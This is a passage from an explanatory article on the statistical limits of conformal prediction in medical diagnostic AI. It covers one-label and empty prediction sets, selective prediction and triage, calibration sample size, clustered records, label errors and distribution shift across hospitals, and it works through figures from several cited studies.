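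With three or more diagnoses, a longer set can also omit the correct diagnosis, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the error rate of one-label sets. This matters for newer methods such as *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025), which is designed to produce more one-label sets while maintaining overall coverage. In a two-class task without empty sets, the extra one-label sets would lower their error rate, because the number of misses stays the same. With seven diagnoses, some misses could move from longer sets into one-label sets without changing overall coverage.

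### Empty sets and how software hides them

A tool can return no diagnosis at all when the model is more accurate than the coverage target requires. With the one-minus-probability score and a threshold of 0.30, for example, a label needs a probability of at least 0.70 to enter the set. A patient with 0.55 for cancer and 0.45 for benign gets neither label. In a two-class task, this tool never returns both labels, because two probabilities of at least 0.70 would add up to more than 1. It reaches its 10% miss rate partly by leaving borderline patients without an answer.

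With this score, then, an empty set is a sign of doubt. *Classification*, in the documentation of the Python library MAPIE, warns that the score tends to produce empty sets at the border between two classes. The documentation of predictset, an R package, says instead that a set can be empty for a case the model is confident about. That is also correct for the randomised version of adaptive prediction sets, which sometimes drops even a very probable label so that coverage does not exceed the target. A doctor therefore can't interpret an empty set without knowing which score the developers chose.

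Most doctors will never see an empty set, because software often removes them. MAPIE's adaptive method always includes at least one label by default. In puncc, another Python library, users can avoid empty sets by turning off randomisation, according to its documentation, *Classification*. Lightning UQ Box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.raps* disallows them unless the user changes a setting. By default, predictset replaces each empty set with the single most probable class.

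Replacing empty sets with the likelier label raises coverage but can make one-label answers less reliable. Suppose a tool gives 940 of 1,000 patients one label, which is wrong for 40, and gives the other 60 an empty set. Coverage is 90%, and the error rate of the one-label answers is 4.3%. The software then gives those 60 patients the likelier label, but because they are borderline cases, it is right for only 30. Coverage rises to 93%, but 70 of the 1,000 one-label answers are now wrong, or 7%. The output also no longer shows which 60 patients an empty set would have marked for review.

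### One-label answers in prostate pathology

Researchers have nonetheless used one-label sets to filter for reliable predictions. In an early medical example, *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) describe conformal prediction as "a quality control system for ensuring that only reliable predictions are made". Their model detects cancer in images of prostate biopsies. They set separate thresholds for benign and cancerous tissue, both at a nominal coverage of 99.9%, and flagged for a pathologist every biopsy whose set contained both labels.

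The first test used 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training images. The tool flagged 175 of them (22%) and gave 619 a single label. One of those labels was wrong, a cancer labelled benign. The model without conformal prediction made 14 errors on the same 794 biopsies.

Another test used 179 biopsies with rare types of tissue that pathologists also find hard to diagnose. The model alone made 44 errors. With conformal prediction there were three, but the tool flagged 143 biopsies (80%) and gave a single diagnosis for the other 36. Olsson and colleagues report the error rate as 2%, which is three out of all 179 biopsies. A pathologist deciding whether to trust a single diagnosis needs the error rate among those 36, which is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 22%. The nominal miss rate was 0.1%. Of 108 benign biopsies that resemble cancer, the tool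 gave a single diagnosis for two, and it wrongly called both cancer.

These biopsies were deliberately unlike the calibration cases, so the theorem did not apply to them. Avoiding 41 of 44 errors is still a real benefit, but the 99.9% figure was doubtful from the start. A 99.9% threshold needs at least 999 calibration cases in each class, and the calibration set contained only 471 benign and 366 cancerous biopsies. With so few cases, the standard formula would have put both labels in every set. The calculation Olsson and colleagues describe in effect uses the largest calibration score in each class as the threshold. The permitted miss rate is therefore 1/472 for benign tissue and 1/367 for cancer, which is two to three times the stated 0.1%.

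The tool also graded the 354 cancers in the first test on a five-point scale, with a nominal coverage of 67%. It gave 174 of them a single, correct grade. Another 98 had sets that missed the true grade, and 10 had empty sets. The published results do not break down these 98 sets by size. If all 98 contained one grade, 36% of the single grades were wrong, slightly more than the 33% for the model alone. So it's unclear whether the filter made the grades more reliable. Olsson and colleagues interpret an empty set as a sign that a biopsy is very different from the training data, but with their probability-based score, it may only mean that no grade was probable enough.

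### Are one-label answers more accurate anyway?

Mehrtens and colleagues cite this study among others and call the practice "an incorrect application". They object that conformal prediction controls neither the accuracy nor the number of one-label sets. If one-label answers are more accurate than the rest, it is because the model's own probabilities separate easy cases from hard ones, so a developer could just as well accept the most confident predictions directly.

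They concede that one-label sets are often more accurate in practice, as on HAM10K, where the coverage of these sets was above the target. A more recent example is a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated what they call a definitive-answer error rate, the share of wrong answers among patients who received a single subtype. For one version of the system, conformal prediction with a nominal coverage of 99% reduced this rate by 84.8%, to 1.9%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an improvement from about one error in 8 patients to one in 100, but 1.9% is closer to one in 50.

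The definite answers were far more accurate than the model's unfiltered predictions, but their error rate was still nearly twice the 1% that a user would probably expect. The discrepancy can be larger, as in an example from *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) where the error rate is acceptable across all cases but unacceptably high among those selected because their prediction sets contain only one label.

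The formula weakens the objection somewhat, since a developer can use it to estimate the error rate and try other values of α. But this controls the error rate only indirectly, so a hospital that wants at most 5% of definite answers to be wrong would do better to make that the target.

### Setting a limit on errors among accepted predictions

Selective prediction does this. The tool gives a single answer when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains, leaving the patient to the clinician. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a version that chooses a confidence threshold λ so that

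P(top diagnosis is correct | its probability ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The condition after the bar restricts the statement to accepted predictions, which marginal coverage does not do. The method also produces a threshold that satisfies the limit with a chosen probability of at least 1 − δ, such as 95%, over the draw of calibration patients, rather than only on average across all possible calibration sets.

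*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (2026) describes how to choose the cut-off. The developers fix 26 candidate thresholds in advance, from 0.50 to 1.00. For each one, they count the errors among the calibration patients above it, then use a binomial test to check whether so few errors would be very unlikely if the true error rate exceeded α. Because any of the 26 tests could pass by luck, each may use only 1/26 of the permitted failure probability δ. The lowest threshold that passes becomes the cut-off. If none passes, the tool acts on no predictions.

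A stricter error limit requires many more calibration patients. With δ = 5%, a threshold can pass at a 10% error limit only if at least 60 calibration patients lie above it, even if the model is right about all of them. For a 1% limit, the minimum is 623. A higher threshold also leaves fewer patients above it, which makes the test harder to pass.

Mehrtens and colleagues found that the accuracy they could guarantee began to fall once the threshold excluded too many images. This happened on both HAM10K and CAMELYON17, a collection of lymph-node images with annotated tumours. On CAMELYON17, they could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

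Selective classification still assumes that calibration patients and new patients are exchangeable. It also doesn't guarantee how many patients will get an answer. Its error limit is an average over all patients who get one, so most of the errors could be missed melanomas.

*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* illustrates the first two points with its own selective policy. On images from the original source, the policy accepted 32% of cases and was right about 97.9% of them. On a second collection of images, it accepted only 11.5% of cases, but its accuracy on them still fell to 93.0%.

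### Conformal triage of head CT scans

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. Its model estimates the probability of a serious abnormality, such as a haemorrhage or a tumour. The tool then uses two thresholds, rather than prediction sets, to divide the scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups, and it abstains on the uncertain ones.

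The guarantees apply to two measures that doctors already use. The positive predictive value is the share of high-risk scans that are abnormal, and the negative predictive value is the share of low-risk scans that are normal. The procedure chooses each threshold with a binomial bound, much as above, so a hospital can set a stricter target for the low-risk group, where an error means missing an abnormality.

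The researchers calibrated on 3,000 of 9,122 scans whose labels came from a text search of radiology reports, and tested on the rest. They aimed for a positive predictive value of 90% and a negative predictive value of 95%. Compared with a single threshold that achieved the same negative predictive value, their method reduced false positives from 233 (45%) to 8 (5%) and abstained on 14% of scans. However, the results table lists an abstention rate of only 4.8% for the settings that the text describes.

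Part of the large fall in false positives comes from flagging fewer scans. The percentages appear to be shares of the positive results. If so, positive results fell from about 520 to about 160, and correct positives fell from roughly 285 to 150. The abnormal scans no longer flagged would then have gone into the uncertain group or, worse, the low-risk group. For a hospital that wants to read urgent scans first, losing those correct positives matters as much as the false alarms.

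The method requires representative, accurately labelled calibration scans from the hospital itself. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested it on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled. The target was again 95%, but the negative predictive value was between 87% and 94%, depending on how they combined the model's outputs. They attribute the shortfall to the calibration labels, which probably counted some overlooked abnormalities as normal. Both sets of scans came from the same hospital, so local data alone did not make the calibration set representative.

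The paper also describes its goal as guaranteeing predictive values, but its formula for that goal limits the false positive rate, the share of normal scans that the tool calls abnormal. If 100 of 1,000 scans are abnormal, a tool with a false positive rate of 10% flags 90 of the 900 normal scans. If it also flags 90 of the abnormal ones, only half of its alarms are correct, which is a positive predictive value of 50%. The formula is probably a mistake, because the calibration step counts results among the scans above the threshold, as a predictive value requires. A buyer should still check whether a vendor means the predictive value or the false positive rate.

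### Acting on some patients and deferring the others

Conformal triage gives the doctor no further help with patients in the uncertain group. StratCP, a 2026 method by Ying Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik, adds a prediction set for each of these patients. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP's two stages.

The first stage selects patients for whom a doctor could act on the prediction immediately. It limits the false discovery rate to a level such as 5%, where that rate is the expected share of wrong predictions among the selected patients. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025) points out that ordinary coverage methods can't do this directly.

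StratCP gives each patient a p-value, a number that is small when the model's score would be unusual for someone without the predicted condition. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common way to choose a cut-off for such p-values. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) uses it to select low-risk cancer patients. With 100 patients and a 5% limit, the procedure selects 20 only if the 20th smallest p-value is no higher than 1%. Even if none of the 100 had the condition, about one would have a p-value that low by chance, and one patient is 5% of the 20 selected.

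The second stage gives a prediction set to each patient the first stage deferred. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a threshold calibrated on all patients would be wrong for them. StratCP applies its selection rule to the calibration patients too, and sets the threshold using only those it would have deferred. The coverage guarantee then applies to the deferred group.

StratCP's developers tested it on predictions of whether a brain tumour has an IDH mutation, which pathologists normally confirm with a molecular test. With the error limit set at 5%, 4.6% of StratCP's positive predictions were wrong, compared with 9.6% among the patients selected by standard conformal prediction.

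In a test with 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the error limit. Standard conformal prediction selected an average of 97.5 patients with 4.0% errors, compared with 119.2 patients and 4.8% errors for StratCP. One-label sets can therefore stay within the limit, but standard conformal prediction does not guarantee that they will. A version of StratCP for electronic health records, also called *Act or Defer*, controls the false discovery rate separately for each class, with the largest reported gains for rarer and more serious conditions.

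StratCP needs labelled calibration patients from the setting where the hospital will use it. Its limit is also weaker than that of selective classification, because it applies to an average over repeated use. If the tool selects 20 patients at a time with a false discovery rate of 5%, an average of about one prediction per batch will be wrong, but a particular batch may contain three errors. A batch with no selections counts as having no errors, so when selections are rare, the error rate in the remaining batches can be well above 5%.

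## How the calibration sample limits the guarantee

The 90% guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, but a hospital usually calibrates once and keeps the same threshold for months. If the calibration patients happened to be easy cases, the threshold is too low, and the hospital uses it to build every later patient's prediction set.

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. This point is often made when the method is presented, and it makes the method look ideal for medicine, where labelled cases are scarce. Kladny and colleagues object to the argument because they worry that it encourages hospitals to calibrate on far too few patients.

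### The colon-tissue experiment

They tested this on NCT-CRC-HE-100K, a collection of small image patches from stained slides of colon tissue. The model assigned each patch to one of nine tissue types, two of which are associated with colorectal cancer. They trained it on 10,000 patches and split the rest into two parts. From one part, they drew many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 patches and used each set to compute a threshold with a 90% coverage target. They then measured the coverage each threshold achieved on the other part.

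Average coverage across the calibration sets was above 90%, in line with the theorem. But with only 10 patches, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. According to the paper, shortfalls this large disappeared only with 200 patches.

Published averages do not show this spread. In the spine study described earlier, the 90.1% is an average over 100 calibrations, each on about 20 patients, but a hospital would calibrate only once.

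### Why coverage varies between calibration sets

The 19% follows from the small calibration sample, whatever the tissue or the quality of the model. With n = 10 and α = 0.1, the threshold's rank is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten calibration scores. Coverage is the share of future patients who score no higher than the threshold. It falls below 85% only if all ten calibration scores are among the lowest 85% of scores in the whole patient population. Each score has a 0.85 probability of being in that range, so the probability for ten independent patients is 0.85¹⁰ = 0.197, or about 20%.

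The same reasoning works for other sizes. If the threshold is the score in position k, coverage falls below 85% when at least k of the n calibration scores lie among the lowest 85%. For independent patients and scores without ties, this means that coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋.

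The brackets mean rounding down. Angelopoulos and Bates credit this result to Vovk. For 10 patients it gives Beta(10, 1). For 200 patients, l is 20.1 rounded down to 20, which gives Beta(181, 20). Coverage is below 85% only if at least 181 of the 200 scores lie among the lowest 85%, where we would expect 170. The probability of this is 1.5%, so such shortfalls are rare with 200 patients.

The table shows what the formula gives for a 90% target. The last column is the coverage that 95% of calibrations reach or exceed.

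| Calibration patients | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage reached by 95% of calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 35% | 20% | 74% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 43% | 11% | 83% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 45% | 6% | 85% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 47% | 1.5% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 48% | under 0.1% | 88% |

As the calibration set grows, the chance of falling short of 90% coverage rises towards one half, but any shortfall becomes smaller. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, simulated 10,000 calibrations and obtained the spread in coverage that the formula predicts. With 100 cases, around 10% of calibrations had coverage below 86%.

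The spread in coverage across calibration samples shrinks slowly as the samples get larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues give its variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so halving the typical deviation takes about four times as many patients. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculated that 128 calibration cases are enough to keep coverage within 5 percentage points of a 90% target in 95% of calibrations. Keeping it within 1 point equally often takes 3,448 cases.

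Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases as a rule of thumb. At a 90% target, coverage then lies between 88% and 92% in about 96% of calibrations, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). That is probably close enough for most purposes, but 1,000 cases are less adequate for higher targets. At a 99% target, the formula gives a miss rate from about 0.5% to 1.7%, a difference that presumably matters to a hospital that asks for 99%.

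Since all future patients share one threshold, their misses are also linked. Marques F. shows that if the tool has covered s of the first m new patients, the chance that it covers the next one is

(k + s) / (n + m + 1).

With 10 calibration patients, the first new patient has a 10/11 chance of being covered, or 91%. If the tool then covers only six of the first ten new patients, the chance for the eleventh falls to 16/21, or 76%. The four misses are evidence that the threshold is too low, but a doctor who assumes each patient has an independent 90% chance of being covered would attribute them to bad luck.

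Frequent recalibration would bring practice closer to the theorem, but Kladny and colleagues consider it infeasible in a clinic. It would also use the data poorly, because twelve monthly recalibrations, each on 10 new patients, would all be as unreliable as the first. If the mix of patients has not changed, the hospital would do better to pool the 120 patients and set one threshold.

### A guarantee for a tool calibrated once

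There is a stronger guarantee that fits a single calibration:

P( P(Y ∈ C(X) | calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the coverage of the tool the hospital has. The outer probability is taken over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets produce a tool that covers at least 90% of patients. The idea is much older than conformal prediction. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces it to tolerance regions, which statisticians have studied since the 1940s.

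Vovk proved that ordinary conformal prediction already satisfies this guarantee for suitable values of ε and δ, and gave the exact condition. One way a hospital can use the result is to keep the same threshold, and so the same prediction sets, but report the lower coverage figure in the last column of the table. For example, a vendor who calibrated on 200 patients for a 90% target could say, with 95% confidence, that the tool's coverage is at least 86%.

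Alternatively, the developers can keep the 90% figure and raise the threshold. They set it at the lowest calibration score that gives at most a 5% chance of coverage below 90%. With 100 calibration patients, that is the 96th-lowest score instead of the 91st, and average coverage rises to 95%. With 1,000 patients, it is the 916th instead of the 901st, and average coverage is only 91.5%. In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) automates this choice for tools with two possible answers and lets the user set a separate requirement for each answer.

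A higher threshold admits more diagnoses, so the prediction sets grow by an amount that depends on the model and is hard to predict. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest checking the sets afterwards and, if they have become too vague to use, accepting either a lower minimum coverage or less confidence in it. Set size also depends on the formula used to choose the target coverage. Vovk offers a simpler rule that lowers the permitted miss rate by √(−ln δ / 2n). With 1,000 patients and the same requirement, developers following this rule would aim for 93.9% average coverage, although the exact calculation shows that 91.5% is enough. Their tool would give doctors longer lists of diagnoses than the requirement needs.

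The stronger guarantee also needs more calibration patients before it can produce anything useful. For 90% coverage, it needs at least 29, while the ordinary guarantee needs nine. With 28 patients, even using the largest score as the threshold gives coverage below 90% in 0.9²⁸ = 5.2% of calibrations, just over the 5% allowed. For 95% coverage, the ordinary guarantee needs 19 patients and the stronger one needs 59. For 99%, they need 99 and 299. Hospitals that set separate thresholds for each group or diagnosis need this many patients in each one.

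Kladny and colleagues think that the stronger guarantee is informative only for very large calibration sets. This seems too pessimistic for a single overall threshold, since a minimum coverage of 86% from 200 patients is useful. Their view is fair for rare diseases, where a hospital may take many years to collect 200 confirmed cases. Even with plenty of data, up to 5% of calibrations will miss the stated minimum. A hospital cannot tell from the calibration scores alone whether its own calibration is among them, so it has to test the tool on other patients.

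### Many records from one patient

The n in these formulas counts independent cases. A medical dataset may hold thousands of images or recordings but come from a small number of people, and records from one person tend to resemble each other. The colon-tissue experiment has this weakness too, because its calibration sets consisted of patches rather than patients.

The usual way to express the loss is an effective sample size. If each patient contributes m records, and ρ is the correlation between records from the same patient, n records are worth about

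n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is zero, nothing is lost. If ρ is 1, every further record from a patient is worthless, and only the number of patients counts.

In *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, Kafentzis and Selisios (2026) used 9,772 half-second cough recordings from 1,105 people in seven countries. Coughs from one person share the same airways, microphone, room and stage of disease, but calibrating on individual coughs would have treated each person's recordings, about nine on average, as separate patients. Kafentzis and Selisios instead averaged the model's probabilities over each person's coughs, then calibrated and tested on those averages.

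Average coverage was about 90% and 95% for those two targets. At the 90% target, the tool gave 56–57% of people a single answer when it used sound alone, and gave the others both "tuberculosis" and "no tuberculosis". Adding clinical information such as age and symptoms raised the share with a single answer to 68–69%. Kafentzis and Selisios did not also calibrate on single coughs, so the study shows that calibrating by person can work, but not how badly calibrating by cough fails. A clinic would also have to use the tool in the same way. An average of nine coughs varies less than one cough, so a threshold based on averages does not suit a patient who records only one.

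In *PathoSafe*, a malaria study, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the damage more directly. They tested software that labels single blood cells as infected or uninfected in images from a cheap portable microscope. They degraded the images with blur, noise and colour changes, and restored them with a small neural network. They then calculated a certificate, an upper limit on the error rate that should hold with 95% confidence. The certificate concerns wrong labels rather than the coverage of prediction sets, but it depends on the same assumption that calibration cases are exchangeable.

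The calibration data consisted of 3,605 cells from only 30 slides. He and colleagues do not estimate ρ, but even a modest value of 0.1 would make the sample equivalent to about 280 independent cells. When they treated every cell as independent, the certified upper limit on the error rate was 5.4%. They then re-split the slides 200 times, and this limit held in only 40 of the splits (20%). When they treated each slide as one case, the limit was 25.2%, and it held in every split.

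The two limits lead to opposite decisions. Without the restoration network, the model made errors on 23.9% of the degraded cells. The cell-level limit of 5.4% is below that rate, so it seems to prove that the network helps, but the slide-level limit of 25.2% is above it and does not. He and colleagues estimate that a valid proof would take at least 38 independent slides, so a few more slides would have helped more than thousands of extra cells.

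The 20% figure is less reliable than it looks because all 200 divisions reused the same small pool of slides, and because it comes from only one dataset. He and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis on breast tissue but discarded the results because their records were inconsistent about the number of patients.

The effect on coverage itself was milder. The same software uses a conformal threshold to send unfamiliar cells to a specialist, and it is meant to accept 95% of ordinary cells from the malaria dataset. Over the 200 divisions, it accepted 95.0% on average, and the middle 95% of results ranged from 93.2% to 96.5%. It fell below the target in 98 divisions, as expected, since about half of all calibrations do. But the range was wider than the 94.3% to 95.7% that the formula gives for 3,605 independent cells. Chance variation in the test cells explains some of the extra width, and clustering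 probably explains much of the rest. A single calibration can therefore be much less reliable than the number of cells suggests, even when average coverage matches the target.

A buyer should therefore ask how many patients are in the calibration set and look up that number in the table above. If a vendor reports 3,605 cells from 30 people, the size of the calibration set is closer to the first row than to the last.

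### Errors in the recorded diagnosis

All the calculations so far treat the recorded diagnosis as correct. Kladny and colleagues, for example, assume that experts have labelled the data reliably. But the procedure uses whatever diagnosis is recorded, so the guarantee applies to that diagnosis, whether or not it is correct. In the cough study, the reference was a sputum test, so the 90% is the share of people whose prediction set contained their test result.

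Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a wrong diagnosis on record, and that the prediction sets contain the recorded diagnosis for 900. Because the recorded and true diagnoses differ for only those 50 patients, the sets contain the true diagnosis for between 850 and 950 patients. In general, if a share e of the records is wrong, coverage of the true diagnoses is within e of coverage of the recorded diagnoses.

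The direction of the effect depends on the kind of error. If a clerk sometimes picks the wrong entry from a menu, the model will usually give that entry a low probability. These patients get high nonconformity scores, which push the threshold up. If none of the 50 wrong entries is in that patient's set, all 900 successes are among the 950 patients with correct records, and coverage for them is 94.7%. Random mistakes of this kind mostly make the tool's lists longer than they need to be.

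Shared mistakes are more dangerous. If radiologists tend to overlook the same subtle sign, a model trained on their reports will learn to overlook it too. Its set then contains the report's wrong diagnosis and omits the true one, but the patient still counts as covered. If this happens for all 50 patients, true coverage is 85%. A test that uses reports from the same radiologists would still show 90%, even with more patients.

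Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis does not solve the problem either. If 200 patients have melanoma but 40 of them are recorded as having an ordinary mole, the melanoma threshold is based only on the other 160, and covers 90% of those, or 144. The 40 missed cases are likely to be the least typical. If the tool lists melanoma for 10 of them, it covers 154 of the 200 melanomas, or 77%.

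The head CT study gives a rough idea of the effect's size, although it measured predictive values rather than coverage. On the carefully labelled scans, the negative predictive value fell up to 8 percentage points short of its target, probably because the reports behind the calibration labels had missed some abnormalities. The spine study also took its labels from reports but did not check its coverage against a fresh expert reading, so its 90.1% could contain a similar error.

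Sometimes no single correct label exists because experts disagree. Developers often choose the label by majority vote, which removes the disagreement from the data. Suppose that experts agree on 800 of 1,000 skin lesions and split 60 to 40 on the other 200. A tool's output includes the agreed diagnosis for 700 of the 800, and only the majority's diagnosis for each disputed lesion. Its coverage is 90% when measured against the majority vote, but (700 + 120)/1,000, or 82%, when measured against the opinion of one expert chosen at random for each lesion. Doctors would most want to see both diagnoses for the disputed lesions.

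One remedy is to calibrate on the opinion of a randomly chosen expert for each patient instead of the majority vote. The rank argument still holds, so the guarantee covers a randomly chosen expert's opinion of a new patient. The sets will tend to include both diagnoses when experts are often divided. This does not help when all the experts make the same mistake, which only a better reference test or later follow-up of the patients can correct.

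Better labels cost more money, so hospitals may have to choose between many cheap labels and a few good ones. With a 90% target and 3,000 patients, 95% of calibrations cover the recorded diagnosis at least 89% of the time. With 200 patients, that minimum falls to 86%. The larger set gains about three points, and shared errors in 3% of its labels could cancel that gain. When labels come from automatic searches of old reports, that error rate is quite plausible, and 200 carefully checked patients may well be the better calibration set.

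## What happens when patients differ from the calibration data

A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool often gets a threshold that the vendor computed from patients elsewhere. The coverage guarantee assumes that the hospital's patients come from the same population as those calibration patients. If they do not, the guarantee no longer applies, and the tool's coverage may be far from the nominal 90%.

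*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a difference between the populations affects coverage only if it affects the nonconformity scores, because coverage depends on how these scores compare with the threshold. Coverage can also rise, for instance if the new patients are easier to diagnose.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let X again stand for the patient information given to the tool and Y for the true diagnosis. A shift can affect the findings X, how often each diagnosis Y occurs, or the relationship between X and Y.

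In covariate shift, the distribution of findings, P(X), changes, but the probability of each disease given the findings, P(Y | X), stays the same. A new scanner is the usual clinical example. Olsson and colleagues isolated its effect using 449 prostate biopsy slides that had each been scanned on two makes of scanner. They trained their model on images from one make and tested it on both, so the tissue and the pathologist's diagnosis were identical. The error rate matched the tolerated rate on the scanner used in training, but was too high on the other scanner at every level they tried. A new scanner can also change P(Y | X). If it gives healthy tissue the colour that tumours had on the old machine, the same pixels now correspond to a different diagnosis.

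In label shift, the frequency of diseases, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of features among patients with a given disease, P(X | Y), stays the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, consider this a reasonable assumption in medicine because diseases cause symptoms. Their example is a model trained in ordinary times and used during a pandemic.

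In concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes, so the same findings point to a different disease. Before 2020, fever and rapid breathing in a hospital patient often meant a bacterial infection, but during the pandemic they could equally mean COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* followed a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. These figures count only alerts, so they do not show how many were wrong. The hospitals also had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were probably sicker on average. The pandemic likely caused all three kinds of shift at once.

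### When a disease becomes more common

A change in disease frequency can lower coverage even if the tool performs exactly as before on every type of patient. If μ is the share of patients who have the disease, C₁ the coverage among them and C₀ the coverage among healthy patients, overall coverage is

C = (1 − μ)C₀ + μC₁.

Suppose a tool covers 95% of healthy patients and 60% of diseased ones. If one patient in seven has the disease, overall coverage is 90%. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have it, coverage is 77.5%. In a screening programme where one person in 20 has it, coverage is 93%, which is higher than the vendor promised, even though the tool still covers only 60% of diseased patients.

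Mehrtens and colleagues resampled test images from CAMELYON17, a collection of lymph-node images, to change the share that showed a tumour. Coverage no longer met the target, although the images themselves stayed the same. A better model does not reliably prevent this. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a three-class task and used the best possible classifier for the original mix, but coverage still fell short when the class shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%.

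A tool with a separate threshold for each diagnosis keeps its 90% coverage when the mix of diagnoses changes, because it has 90% coverage within each diagnosis. This works only as long as patients with each diagnosis resemble those in the calibration data.

### Tests at other hospitals

CAMELYON17 contains slides from five clinics, so Mehrtens and colleagues could also test what happens when a tool is used at new clinics. They trained their networks on small image patches from three clinics and calibrated on 1,000 patches. On further patches from the same three clinics, the networks were 97.6% accurate and coverage matched the target. On patches from the other two clinics, coverage fell below the target. They then recomputed the threshold using 1,000 patches from the new clinics, which restored the coverage.

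The loss appears only as a curve, without numbers. Recalibration also probably looks better than it would in practice. The collection has 50 slides, so the two new clinics supplied about 20 if all the clinics contributed equally. With so few slides, the patches for recalibration and for testing must often have come from the same slide, and coverage on the next patient's slide could be lower.

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to predict the risk of chronic kidney disease (CKD), using records from a hospital in Vellore, India. Eniolade used 60 further patients to set conformal thresholds with a 90% coverage target, then tested the models on 61 other patients from Vellore and 97 from a hospital in Boston.

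| Model | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Boston patients with one label | Share of those labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 100% | 76% |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 80% | 74% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 23% | 47% | 52% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 94% | 77% |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 99% | 75% |

Every Boston patient received either a single label or an empty set. A doctor there would have seen a single label for most patients, and about three-quarters of those labels would have been wrong. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

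The logistic regression model covered 23.7% of the Boston patients, exactly the share who had kidney disease. It most likely classified all 97 patients as having the disease. Three of the other models had similar coverage and probably did much the same.

This was a stress test, as Eniolade says, not an estimate of the usual loss. The 97 patients, 23 of them with the disease, came from a small public sample intended for testing software. Seven of the models' 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. The models could also barely tell sick patients from healthy ones in Boston. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, was between 0.48 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. In Vellore, all five models had a perfect AUROC of 1.00.

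Kidney disease was also much rarer in the Boston sample, at 24% compared with 62.5% in Vellore, but this explains little of the drop in coverage. The random forest's prediction sets left out the correct diagnosis for only two of the 61 Vellore test patients. Even if both were among the 23 healthy patients, the lower rate of disease alone would have left coverage at about 93%. Most of the drop must have come from the missing inputs and other differences between the two sets of records.

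Eniolade scored the models on a checklist for clinical readiness, and four of the five passed the interpretability item because at least 70% of Boston patients received a single label. Eniolade concedes in the discussion that this rate means little without the coverage.

Other studies found smaller losses. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2% on a second collection of images, although the tool had a separate threshold for each diagnosis. The average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 labels and the share of one-label sets fell from 51% to 26%, so a doctor would at least have noticed that the tool's predictions had become less certain.

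*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* sorted pancreatic tumours from a new group of patients into two subtypes. At a coverage target of 95%, three of the four conformal methods covered about 85% of patients, and the fourth covered 78%. Nearly all the prediction sets had one label, so their size gave no warning of the shortfall. At a target of 80%, all four methods covered at least 81%, so a hospital that checked only that setting would have missed the problem. When nearly every set has one label, coverage is close to the model's accuracy, whatever the target.

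### The same confidence in different documents

Language models that extract facts from medical text have a similar problem when the type of document changes. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, tested GPT-4.1 on 1,000 US drug labels, and both GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick on 100 chest X-ray reports. The models extracted items such as drug names, side effects and X-ray findings.

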